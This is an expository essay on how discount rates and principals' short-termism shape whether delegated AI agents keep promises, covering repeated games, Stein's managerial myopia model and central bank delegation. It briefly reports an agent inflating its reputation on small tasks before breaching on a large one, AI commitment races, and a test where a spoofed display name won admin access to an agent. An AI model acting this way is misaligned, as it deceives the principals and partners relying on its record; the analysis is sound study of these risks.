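# Principals' short-termism and the effective discount rate of delegated AI agents

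## Why patience matters for reputation, and whose patience is in question

A manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy its parts. In January the agent promised a castings supplier that the manufacturer would buy a fixed quantity at an agreed price until December, and the supplier turned away other customers to make room. In March a rival offers the same castings for less, and switching would save the manufacturer $300,000 this quarter. The promise was too loose for the supplier to sue over, but the supplier can refuse to deal with the manufacturer again. The manufacturer would then lose the supplier's goodwill (early delivery and priority when stock is scarce), which is worth about $100,000 a year.

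Whether $100,000 a year is worth more than $300,000 now depends on the discount rate applied to later years. When software makes the promises, whose rate that is becomes less obvious than it seems.

The manufacturer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Its buying system is a delegated agent, an AI system that negotiates, trades or makes promises for a principal. The discount rate, r, is the rate at which a future payoff loses weight with each period of delay. The discount factor, δ, is the weight given to a payoff one period away, and equals 1/(1+r). A dollar due next year is worth about 95 cents today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about 67 cents at 50%.

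The effective discount rate is the rate that would explain a party's actual choices, whatever their cause. A purchasing manager may care a good deal about the company's prospects ten years out and still choose as if she discounted at 50%, because her bonus depends on this quarter, she expects to lose her job, or the supplier may go bankrupt first. The cause matters a great deal for working out how to change the behaviour, but not for predicting whether the promise will hold.

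### How patient a party has to be

The standard model of promise-keeping is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two parties either keeps its word or breaks it. If both keep it, each earns R, the reward. If both break it, each earns P, the punishment. If only one breaks it, that party earns T, the temptation, and the other earns S. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S.

In a single round, each party does better by breaking its word, whatever the other does. Playing a known number of rounds helps little, because both parties will break their word in the last round, which leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Game Theory*, a university handout, explains that this unravelling stops if play may always continue into another round, because each side can then answer a breach today with breaches later.

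The harshest such answer is permanent punishment, which game theorists call the grim trigger. Each party keeps its word until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks its own for ever. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, another university handout, tests strategies of this kind by adding up discounted payoffs. A party that always keeps its word collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A party that breaks it now collects T once and P ever after:

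T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping one's word pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of 100% per round, so with yearly rounds even a company that discounts at 50% a year would keep its promises. The result depends heavily on the temptation, T. If T rises to 12 and R and P stay the same, the threshold rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. The company that discounts at 50% has a discount factor of about 0.67, so it would now break its promises, while one that discounts at 5% would still keep them.

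Written in terms of r, the same condition is easier to apply to a business:

T − R ≤ (R − P)/r.

The left side is the one-off gain from a breach. The right side is the reputational stake, which is the present value of the future dealings a party loses if others see it break its word. It equals the loss in each later period divided by the discount rate. If the lost dealings are worth v a year, starting next year and continuing for ever, their present value is v/(1+r) + v/(1+r)² + …, which sums to v/r.

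The stake is 20v at a discount rate of 5% a year and 2v at 50%. For the manufacturer, whose v is $100,000, the stake is $2 million at the lower rate and $200,000 at the higher one. The $300,000 saving falls between these amounts, so the promise to the supplier holds only at discount rates below about 33%.

Even an impatient party keeps some promises. The manufacturer at 50% would still pass up a breach worth $150,000. A long record of small promises kept therefore doesn't show whether a buyer is patient, since an impatient one would keep them too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a set of proposals for handing tasks to AI agents, includes graduated authority, under which agents with little trust face transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. It also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple,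 low-risk tasks. Under such a scheme, an agent with a high effective discount rate could complete each task honestly until it reached one large enough to make a breach worthwhile.

The formula v/r also assumes that the relationship would otherwise last forever and that nobody forgives a breach. If the supplier has a 20% chance each year of going out of business, that hazard rate (the chance per period that the relationship ends) works like extra discounting. A manufacturer with a 5% discount rate then behaves as if its rate were about 31%, and its stake drops from 20v to 3.2v. If suppliers instead forget a breach after three years, the stake is 2.7v at a 5% discount rate and 1.4v at 50%. Patience still raises the stake, but far less, because most of what a patient party would lose if never forgiven comes after the third year.

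An AI agent's bad reputation may be forgotten, because whoever controls the agent may be able to retire it and start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this option. An agent accumulates a rating and a track record, which together determine how much business customers entrust to it. In each period it either earns a fee f on every unit of that business or seizes a share θ of it and restarts with a damaged or fresh identity. A good reputation therefore raises both the value of honesty and the amount the agent can seize. In the limiting case where reputations change very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, each improvement in reputation makes cheating more attractive if θ exceeds f/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. This threshold is v/r again, with the current period's fee added.

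In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6% and the share an agent can seize at 70%, which puts the switch at a discount factor of about 0.91, or a discount rate a little above 9% per period. The inputs are illustrative, and a period could be a day or a year, so the figure doesn't describe any actual market. It does suggest that a party need not be extremely impatient for reputation to start having the opposite of its intended effect. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats helps because the loss is immediate. In the model, a larger deposit reliably reduces temptation when the cost of tying up the money is below 1 − β per period, a condition that impatient agents meet more easily.

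### Commitment races and the reply from reputation

Much of AI researchers' interest in reputation comes from a worry about bargaining. In a commitment race, each party hurries to be the first to bind itself to an aggressive position, so that the others must give way. The textbook case is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, provided the other sees it happen. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents which choose purely by expected consequences are prone to such races. They threaten whenever they expect the victim to yield, and they yield to credible threats, so each gains a great deal by committing first, even though each would do better if all of them thought longer before committing. Two agents that commit without knowing of each other's commitments can lock in a disaster. For example,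 a buying agent bound never to pay more than $10 and a selling agent bound never to accept less than $12 will not trade, even if both their principals would have been glad to trade at $11.

Delegation may make the problem worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe it. A principal can bind itself by delegating to an AI agent. But some of the agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives the principal a reason to hand over more control than it otherwise would.

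The usual reply is that hardly anyone bargains just once. A buyer known for ultimatums will find that other suppliers quote higher prices or stay away, and a seller known for caving in will attract more ultimatums. Kokotajlo's post grants this for ordinary stakes: even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying. Nor does the reply require that the same two parties ever meet again. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analysed a game in which one player can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. If only the recipient sees what the giver did, nobody gives. If recipients report publicly, a player who gives can expect to receive in the next round, give in the one after, and so on, a stream worth

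−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²),

where γ is the discount factor. Refusing earns nothing now and, once word spreads, nothing later. Giving can therefore sustain itself if γ is at least c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 the threshold is only 0.2. Universal refusal remains an equilibrium too, so patience makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

Having many counterparts can make up for impatience, up to a point. If a party deals with n others, each relationship is worth w a year, and all of them hear of a breach, its stake is nw/r, where r is its discount rate. A company that discounts at 50% and has a hundred suppliers has as much to lose as one that discounts at 5% and has ten. This works only if news of a breach spreads and is linked to the right party. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose unique identifiers for AI agents, on which others could build reputation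 systems.

How far the reply applies to very capable AI remains disputed. Kokotajlo, who labelled his own claims as weakly held, gave several reasons why it might fail for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Such systems could make more devastating threats, their victims might find it harder to retaliate, and they might not believe they have powerful peers who would exploit a show of weakness. He also pointed to the folk theorem, the result that repeated play among patient parties can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including some in which the first to commit dictates terms to the rest. In the notation above, his reasons concern the one-off gain and the value of the dealings at risk, but not r. Yet a high enough r is enough to make the reply fail, even with modest stakes and many watchful counterparts.

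Impatience can also discourage aggression, because a reputation for carrying out threats requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later. Hammond and colleagues call reputation "dual-use" for this reason, while noting that anyone who builds such a reputation must bear the losses from carrying out the threats and escape punishment for them. An impatient bully has less reason to build one, though an impatient victim also has less reason to hold out. Impatience most clearly harms ordinary promises like the one to the castings supplier, where keeping one's word costs money today and the whole return comes later.

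### Whose discount rate?

All of these arguments give each party a single discount rate, but when a party delegates, the principal and the agent can have different rates. The agent may be more patient than its principal, as when a system trained to value long relationships works for a manager who needs savings by the end of March. It may also be less patient, as when a family firm that has bought from the same foundry for forty years deploys a system that treats each negotiation as the only one.

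Models of AI agents mostly leave out the split. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a two-period model of people delegating tasks to AI, the agent puts a weight δ on the fee available now and 1 − δ on what its reputation brings later. Here δ measures the agent's own impatience, whereas in the usual notation a high δ means patience. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise treats reputation as an asset that gives agents a reason to be reliable, since damage to it would limit their future earnings. But the manufacturer's buying agent keeps none of the $300,000, and the manufacturer could replace it next month. Gatta and colleagues come closer to addressing this. They refer to "the agent or the entity controlling it" and ask when reputation can discipline an agent whose identity isn't tied to an accountable principal, but their model still has one decision-maker with one discount factor.

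A real agent usually acts for a chain of principals. In the castings case, the nearest is the user, a purchasing manager with a quarterly savings target. If she expects to change jobs in two years and leave the supplier's anger to her successor, the most she can lose is two years of goodwill, or $200,000. Even if she does not discount at all, her stake is the same as that of an immortal company that discounts at 50%. The next principal is the deploying company, whose name the supplier will remember and which may outlast everyone now working there. The developer that trained the underlying model has a reputation spread across all its customers. One broken promise to one foundry would hardly affect that reputation, but a pattern of them might lose the developer its market. Meanwhile, the developer wants to please the manufacturer, which pays it.

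Executives decide for both the company and the developer, and an executive whom the stock market judges by current earnings may give up later dealings worth more than the immediate gain. Executives answer to shareholders, some of whom are pension funds with liabilities decades away and some of whom will sell within months. Horizons within one chain of delegation can differ by a factor of ten or more, and by the formula v/r, the size of the breach that reputation will deter can differ by as much. Whose discount rate governs the negotiation depends on who sets the agent's instructions, who can override the agent and who bears the loss.

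The supplier, meanwhile, sees only the agent. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players have different discount factors and neither knows the other's. Under that uncertainty, a supplier patient enough to honour a long agreement may still do better to break it first, or never to sign, if it thinks the other side is probably not patient enough to do the same. When it deals with a delegated agent, the supplier has to guess the patience of a manager, a board and shareholders it may never see.

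## Stein's model of managers who sacrifice the future for current earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can be short-sighted even when investors are rational and value the company correctly. The managers in his model practise managerial myopia, which means they give up investments worth more than they cost in order to raise current results. Many economists in the 1980s had concluded that executives who care about their share price have no reason to do this, because the price depends on profits many years away and should fall when they give up a good long-term investment.

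### How the model works

A company's natural earnings, n, are what it would report if its manager never sacrificed anything. They have two parts:

nₜ = zₜ + εₜ.

The permanent part, z, drifts from year to year, and each change lasts. The transitory part, ε, is drawn afresh each year and reflects events such as a strike or a one-off order. Neither the manager nor investors can see the two parts separately, so when earnings rise by $1 million, investors have to estimate how much of the rise will last. Their best estimate of z is a weighted average of natural earnings in this and earlier years, with weight α₀ on the current year.

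This weight depends on k, the variance of the permanent changes divided by the variance of the transitory noise. Stein takes the formula from the economist Bengt Holmström:

α₀ = √(k + k²/4) − k/2.

If k is 0.05, the noise has twenty times the variance of the lasting changes, and α₀ is √0.050625 − 0.025, or 0.2. Investors then treat 20 cents of each unexpected dollar as permanent. If k is 0.5, they treat 50 cents as permanent.

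The manager can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, at the price of lowering next year's by c(b). The model treats this as borrowing from next year, although no bank is involved. She sells an asset too early, or skips an investment. Reported earnings are therefore

eₜ = nₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁).

The first dollar the manager borrows from future earnings costs the company 1 + r next year, where r is the return that investors require on the stock, because she starts by giving up investments that earn barely more than r. Each further dollar means giving up a better investment, so the marginal cost, c′(b), rises. Any borrowing lowers the company's long-run value, and investors cannot see how much she borrows.

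The company pays out all its earnings as dividends. After each payout the manager sells a fraction π of her shares at the market price, P, and keeps the rest. The fraction can represent pressure from the chance of a takeover that forces her to sell, the company's need to issue new stock, or pay that depends on the share price. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. One explanation given in the survey is that insider-dominated boards made hostile takeovers less of a threat in Japan.

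Each year the manager maximises

eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r).

One more dollar of borrowing adds a dollar to this year's dividend. Investors, who cannot tell that she borrowed it, also raise their forecast of every later year's earnings by α₀. A permanent dollar a year is worth 1/r, so the share price rises by α₀/r, and she gains πα₀/r on the shares she sells. Next year's dividend falls by c′(b), but she bears only the fraction 1 − π of that loss. She stops borrowing when the gain equals the cost:

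1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r),

which rearranges to

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r].

If she never sells, π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r, and she borrows nothing.

Suppose that r is 10%, that the manager sells a tenth of her shares, and that α₀ is 0.2. A borrowed dollar adds 20 cents a year to investors' forecasts and so $2 to the company's value, of which she collects 20 cents. The dollar is therefore worth $1.20 to her. A dollar lost next year costs her 90 cents then, or about 82 cents today, so she keeps borrowing until the marginal cost reaches 1.20/0.818, or 1.467. For investments that outsiders cannot see, the lowest expected return she will accept (her hurdle rate) is about 47%, while her shareholders would be content with 10%.

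Nearly a third of this gap would remain even if investors paid no attention to current earnings. With α₀ at zero, c′(b) is 1.1/0.9, which gives a hurdle rate of 22%. The manager receives today's dividend on all her shares, while the people who buy a tenth of them bear a tenth of next year's cost. The buyers cannot see extra borrowing, so they don't pay less for the shares because of it. This part of the formula works like the hazard rate in the castings example.

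With r at 10%, other values of π and α₀ give these hurdle rates:

| Fraction of shares sold (π) | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 47% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 93% | 175% |

More patient investors can make the problem worse. If their discount rate r falls from 10% to 5% in the main example, the manager's hurdle rate rises from 47% to 63%. Investors who discount the future less pay more for each dollar of earnings they believe to be permanent, so the manager gains more by making a dollar borrowed from future earnings look permanent.

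The 47% figure depends on how the manager plans her share sales. Each year the manager in the model acts as if she will sell some shares now and keep the rest forever, but she sells again a year later. Stein acknowledges the inconsistency and suggests that a succession of managers would remove it. If one manager instead plans to sell a tenth of her remaining shares every year, she takes into account that lower earnings next year will reduce the price she gets at her next sale. Once she counts all her future sales, the terms in α₀ cancel and her hurdle rate drops back to 22%. The 47% rate best fits an executive with a single sale ahead of her, and the 22% rate best fits one who will keep selling.

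### Why managers do it although nobody is fooled

Investors understand the manager's incentives and can work out b. They add c(b) − b back to reported earnings to recover natural earnings, so on average they value the company correctly.

The manager's repeated borrowing from future earnings lowers the company's average earnings. Suppose she borrows $1 million every year, and the cost of each extra dollar, in next year's earnings, rises linearly from $1.10 to $1.467. Each year's borrowing then reduces the next year's earnings by about $1.28 million. From the second year on, the company gains $1 million a year from new borrowing and loses $1.28 million to the previous year's, so it reports about $280,000 a year less than if she had never borrowed.

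But stopping would hurt her. If she borrows nothing this year, earnings come in $1 million below what investors expected. They cannot see that she held back, so they take the shortfall as bad news about the business. They cut their forecast of lasting earnings by $200,000 a year, which takes $2 million off the company's value just before she sells. Everyone would do better if she never borrowed and investors expected no borrowing. But if investors expected none, she could raise the price by borrowing, which is why Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

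Economists call this signal-jamming, which means distorting a measure that others use to judge you, even though they expect the distortion and correct for it. Similarly, if every employer assumes that job applicants exaggerate on their CVs, an applicant who writes an honest CV will look worse than she is.

### Which investments suffer

The distortion falls on investments that outsiders cannot observe. If a company builds a factory, investors can see where the money went and allow for it. Stein contrasts this with a company that assigns more staff to look after its clients. The extra service builds loyalty that pays off later, but the company looks less profitable now because investors cannot easily separate the investment from ordinary running costs. Stein also applies the argument to pricing. Where customers find it costly to switch, a company can invest in market share by charging less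 for a while, and a myopic manager will charge too much.

Stein also describes the case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that put over $28 million into more than a dozen young technology firms between 1980 and 1984. Analog carried these stakes at cost, so the firms' losses didn't affect its reported earnings and it had no reason to make them skimp. In 1985 a change in accounting standards required it to report their losses, which averaged 18% of its profits over the next three years. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research continued to grow. This is only one case, and Analog reported the venture losses on a separate line, where investors could have allowed for them.

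Stein doesn't discuss promises, so applying his model to reputation is an inference, though the case of client service makes it a fairly natural one. If the manufacturer keeps its word to the castings supplier, its accounts show $300,000 of extra costs and no entry for the supplier's goodwill. Investors cannot tell whether it paid more to honour a promise or buys badly. A hurdle rate of 47% is also above the 33% at which that promise fails, but the comparison is loose because borrowing in the model reduces the company's earnings in only one year, while losing goodwill reduces them every year.

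Other work supports treating a kept promise as an investment. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, describe trustworthiness as an asset that shareholders own, because it lets a company make implicit contracts, which no court would enforce. For example, a contractor exploring for oil will buy site-specific equipment only if it trusts the oil company not to squeeze its profits afterwards. Once the contractor has paid for the equipment, breaking the implicit contract may well raise the oil company's share price. Flammer and Bansal (2017) found that companies that adopted long-term executive pay invested more in relationships with stakeholders, which is consistent with the inference. The inference is weakest when a breach becomes public, because investors can then learn from the news what the accounts leave out.

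### Other routes to the same result

A manager may worry about today's share price even without planning to sell shares. In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, Stein (1988) considered shareholders who are imperfectly informed about their company. If earnings are low for a while, they may undervalue the stock, and a raider can then buy the company for less than it is worth. Managers therefore protect current profits, especially if they care a great deal about keeping control.

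Takeovers can also threaten promises directly. Shleifer and Summers doubt that people keep their word only to protect their reputations, noting that travellers tip waiters they never expect to see again. They argue that shareholders benefit from appointing managers whom suppliers and staff can trust, often people who have spent decades in the company. A hostile bidder can replace those managers and break the promises they would have kept.

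Narayanan (1985) instead attributes the myopia to a manager's concern for her own reputation. A manager who knows more about her decisions than shareholders do may choose projects with quick profits, because they establish her ability sooner and so raise her wages. This incentive is weaker if she has more experience, a longer contract or a job at a riskier company. A manager can thus care a great deal about her own reputation and still neglect the company's, because the labour market judges her by early results.

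Publishing more information can make myopia worse if the information covers only part of what matters. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, distinguish hard information, such as earnings, from soft information that a company cannot credibly disclose, such as the quality of its culture. In their model, a good company can make an investment that raises its long-run value but also increases its risk of reporting low earnings. Weak companies always report low earnings, so a good company's manager who cares about the share price invests too little, for fear that investors will mistake her company for a weak one. She would invest fully if the company published neither kind of information, or if it could publish both.

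Silence is hard to maintain, however, because a manager with good earnings will want to announce them whatever she said beforehand, so investors will treat silence as bad news. Edmans and colleagues mention Google, which announced when it went public that it would give no earnings guidance, but their model implies that some companies could not keep to such a policy without a legal cap on disclosure.

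### Does the stock market discipline managers instead?

Jensen's *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* took a much more favourable view of stock market pressure. He argued that managers tend to invest too much if left alone, because a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay. The problem is worst when a company has free cash flow, the money left over after it has funded every project worth its cost. The threat of a takeover, or the need to repay debt, forces managers to hand this money to shareholders.

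Jensen accepted that some managers are myopic, for example when they own little stock and their pay depends on accounting earnings, but he saw no evidence that the market is myopic. Share prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced more investment. Investors paid high prices for start-ups with hardly any earnings, such as the biotechnology company Genentech. A US Securities and Exchange Commission study of 324 firms found that firms didn't spend less on research and development when institutions held more of their stock.

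These facts support a far-sighted market, which the signal-jamming model already assumes. Stein rejects the inference that patient investors make managers patient. Suppose investors know that a manager accepts only projects returning at least 47%. When she announces one that costs $100, they know it will pay at least $147 next year, which is worth about $133 today. If she accepted anything above 10%, they could be sure only that the project was worth at least its $100 cost. The share price can therefore rise on such news even when the manager is severely underinvesting, and a higher required return makes the news better.

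The explanation for the start-ups is different. A young company's value may depend on a product that doesn't exist yet, so its current earnings are a poor guide to its future and α₀ is close to zero. Stein reports a joke among analysts of such companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A mature company, whose earnings are informative, faces more pressure. Merging the two can do harm, because managers may take money from the young business to raise the combined earnings.

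The reply on R&D is less satisfying. R&D has its own line in the accounts, so the model implies that managers will cut less visible spending first. The SEC's finding therefore doesn't refute the model, but the model becomes hard to test. Stein concedes that conventional accounting data cannot rule out many important kinds of myopia. Evidence from leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, is similarly ambiguous. Companies that cut both costs and investment after these deals may have eliminated waste, as Jensen would expect, or stopped making useful investments that their accounts recorded as costs.

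Jensen and Stein disagree less about pay than they first appear to. Jensen worried about managers who own too little stock. In Stein's signal-jamming model, a manager's incentive to sacrifice the future for current earnings depends on the fraction of her stock she expects to sell, not on how much she owns. A large holding that she cannot sell for many years would address both concerns.

Jensen himself came to pay more attention to behavioural factors and market inefficiencies, according to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), an assessment of his career. Inefficient prices would distort investment in another way. Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski (2023), in *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies*, model owners who choose an investment that everyone can see and then sell some of their shares in a market that overreacts to news. The owners invest too much if most of the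 risk is of unusually large gains, because the shares are then overpriced on average, and too little if most of it is of large losses. These distortions disappear when the shares are priced correctly, but the signal-jamming distortion remains.

In this account, the shareholders have the short horizon. Hellwig (2026), in *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis*, develops the idea into a theory of short-termism that requires neither irrational investors nor managers with short-term incentives. Short-termism arises because one generation of shareholders sells to the next at a price that differs from the company's true value. Giving shareholders more power over managers can then leave the economy as a whole worse off.

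A short horizon may also be a sensible precaution. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, argues that managers prefer long projects because these let them extract more from the company, and that insisting on quick results therefore maximises value for some firms. A high hurdle rate therefore does not by itself show that a company is sacrificing its future, since its owners may be patient but distrust the people who propose the projects.

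### Cutting investment to show strength

Investors learn nothing new from signal-jamming, but Aghamolla, Fang and Fu argue in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2022, revised June 2026) that an investment cut can sometimes be informative. In their model, a company's share price has fallen for reasons that investors cannot identify. Its manager knows whether the trouble is temporary or permanent but cannot credibly say so. Cutting investment raises reported earnings, and a company in temporary trouble loses less by cutting than one in lasting decline, which badly needs the investment. High earnings achieved this way therefore suggest that the trouble will pass. A company whose earnings are already strong has no need to cut.

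Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea using an American mutual fund scandal. In September 2003 regulators began to expose illegal trading that eventually implicated 25 fund families. Customers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the offences. The researchers examined 81,574 company-quarters from 2000 to 2006, looking for companies that cut R&D and matched analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent. This happened in 11.2% of company-quarters overall. After the scandal, it was 24.9 percentage points more likely at companies in which the implicated funds held a relatively large stake.

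Among the companies with large stakes, those that met forecasts by cutting R&D had stock returns about 0.9% higher over the three days around the announcement, after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise. Signal-jamming alone would not produce this difference, since investors would already have expected the cut and would respond only to the surprise. These companies' R&D later recovered, and their shares did better over the next two years than those of similar companies that had missed their forecasts.

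The two-year comparison doesn't show that the cuts themselves added value, because the companies that met forecasts may have been healthier than those that missed them. That would fit the signalling explanation, in which healthier companies make the cuts. The test also uses R&D, which is more visible than the client service or pricing in the earlier model, although companies record some R&D under other costs.

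Both explanations can apply at once. Aghamolla and colleagues found that pressure from short-term investors by itself made these cuts more common, and also strengthened the effect of the scandal. They also accept that a company that cuts investment to signal strength invests less than it otherwise would. If the same reasoning extends to promises, which is again an inference, a supplier is most at risk from a basically sound customer having a bad quarter, because that customer has the strongest reason to show good earnings at the supplier's expense.

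## Whose discount rate governs when an agent acts for a principal

When a delegated agent makes a promise, four things determine whose patience protects it: who sets the agent's objective, who can override or replace the agent, whose name carries the reputation, and who bears the loss if that reputation suffers. In a shop run by its owner, one person fills all four roles. In the castings example, the roles may be split among four parties. The developer shapes the buying agent's objective, the purchasing manager can override the agent, the manufacturer's name carries the reputation with the supplier, and the shareholders bear the loss.

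### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

Which discount rate governs depends on the agent's objective and on who can override the agent. If nobody can intervene, the agent acts on the discount rate built into its objective, whoever put it there. An agent told only to minimise this quarter's costs gives later dealings no weight, however patient its principal is. If a principal can intervene, the agent's patience protects a promise only as long as the principal also wants to keep it. Any party with the power to break the promise can do so alone, so the highest effective discount rate among the parties with that power governs. An impatient agent loses that power if its principal approves every decision before it takes effect.

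The name and the loss determine how much the deciding party has at stake. Suppose a breach brings a one-off gain G and costs the business v a year from next year on. The person deciding discounts at r, receives a fraction g of the gain and bears a fraction s of the loss. She keeps the promise if

gG ≤ sv/r.

A manager's effective discount rate is r × g/s, where r is her own discount rate, g is the share of savings her bonus counts, and s is the share of lost goodwill it counts. If she discounts at 10%, and her bonus counts savings in full but lost goodwill at a fifth of its value, she behaves like an owner who discounts at 50%.

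The table applies this to agents and principals that discount at either 10% or 47% a year. The 47% rate is the hurdle rate in Stein's model for a manager about to sell a tenth of her shares. The first two rows assume that the agent's objective includes the later losses.

| Agent's rate | Who can override the agent | Whose name and loss | Rate that governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody | The principal's | 10% |
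| 47% | Nobody | The principal's | 47% |
| 10% | A principal at 47% | The principal's | 47% |
| 47% | A principal at 10%, before each decision | The principal's | 10% |
| 47% | A principal at 10%, only afterwards | The principal's | 47%, unless the principal makes good the breach |
| 10% | A manager at 10% | The company's; the manager feels a fifth of the loss | 50% |
| Either | Anyone | A name that the principal can drop at no cost | None, because nothing is at stake |

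A patient principal can sometimes repair what its agent has done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the head of an online company who used AI tools for advertising and customer service. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured them. Harm caused by delay is harder to repair, for example when a supplier has already turned other customers away.

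### A patient agent with an impatient principal

Suppose a company's dealings with a group of suppliers are worth $1 million a year to it. The reputation that sustains those dealings is worth $10 million at a discount rate of 10%, but only about $2.1 million at 47%. The company can now gain $5 million by breaking its promises to the suppliers. An agent that discounts at 10% will keep the promises, but a principal that discounts at 47% will prefer the $5 million and override the agent if it can.

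The agent and the principal agree that the promise is worth keeping when the temptation is below $2.1 million and not worth keeping when it is above $10 million. In between, the outcome depends on whether the principal notices the opportunity and can act on it in time. So the suppliers need to estimate how likely the principal is to override the agent, and the agent's good record helps them little if it includes no temptations above $2.1 million.

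The estimate also affects how the suppliers behave. Suppose they expect a temptation of this size in one year out of five and think the principal would give in half the time. The relationship then has a 10% chance of ending badly each year. A supplier that discounts at 10% would value a secure relationship at ten times its yearly profit, but it values this one at only 4.5 times. Because it has less than half as much to lose from damaging its reputation, it is more willing to break promises to the company.

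People other than the principal may also be able to interfere with an agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe tests in which a false display name in a new channel was enough to gain administrator access to an agent. A supplier worried about overrides would also have to consider strangers, who have nothing to lose from ruining the company's reputation.

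A short horizon does much less damage when dealings are frequent and cheating is discovered quickly. A discount rate of 47% a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999 per day. If the $1 million arrives evenly through the year, it comes to about $2,700 a day. The principal's stake is then worth roughly 950 days of that income, or $2.6 million. This is higher than $2.1 million because the money starts to arrive tomorrow rather than in a year. If suppliers would promptly find out and stop dealing with the principal, cheating them makes sense only when the gain exceeds about two and a half years of profit from those dealings.

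The promises at risk are the rare, large ones, such as an exclusive supply agreement or a commitment not to exploit a partner that has just built a plant. These figures are based on the assumption that an agent acts on the time horizon in its objective. Experiments are needed to test whether language models do this.

### Delegation as a cure

Economists have often treated a difference in preferences between principal and agent as an advantage. A principal that cannot trust itself to keep a promise may do better by handing the decision to someone with different preferences.

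The best-known case is monetary policy. Workers and companies set wages based on the inflation they expect. The government can then raise output for a while by creating more inflation than they expected. Workers and companies know this, so they expect high inflation from the start. Economists call the government's problem time inconsistency, because the policy it would like to promise in advance differs from the one it will later want to carry out.

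Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, works with a standard model of the problem. In a simplified version, output (measured as a deviation from its natural level) is

y = π − πᵉ + ε,

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and ε is a random shock. The government wants inflation at π* and output at y*, which lies above the natural level of zero. Its loss is

½[(π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²],

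where λ is the weight it puts on output. If it chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, it raises inflation until the last bit of extra output is no longer worth the cost, which happens where π − π* = λ(y* − y). People foresee this, so on average nobody is surprised and y is zero. Average inflation is then π* + λy*. With π* at 2%, y* at 4% and λ at ½, the country has 4% inflation and no extra output to show for it.

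Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In the example, a banker whose λ is ⅛ would bring average inflation down to 2.5%, but she would also cushion the economy less. A shock of −3% would lower output by about 2.7% under her policy, compared with 2% under a policy with society's λ. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

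This banker differs from society in how she weighs inflation against jobs, not in her discount rate, but the same approach should work for promises. An impatient company could appoint a patient agent and let it decide when to keep the company's word. The drawback would carry over too, because a rigidly faithful agent would keep a promise even after circumstances had changed so much that both sides would have agreed to drop it.

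To avoid that drawback, Walsh, and separately Persson and Tabellini, later proposed a contract that penalizes the central banker in proportion to inflation, as Bilbiie recounts. A penalty of λy* per point of inflation, which is 2 in the example, exactly offsets the temptation and brings average inflation back to 2% without distorting the response to shocks. A company could similarly instruct its agent to add a fixed charge to the cost of any breach, which would deter most breaches but still permit one in an emergency.

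Central banking provides some evidence that delegation works. The Reserve Bank of Australia speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* cites several studies that found lower average inflation in countries with more independent central banks. It also reports that inflation is likely to be lower when the government sets the bank's goal but lets the bank choose how to reach it. The evidence is a correlation, and a country whose voters dislike inflation may both protect its central bank and elect governments that would have kept inflation low anyway.

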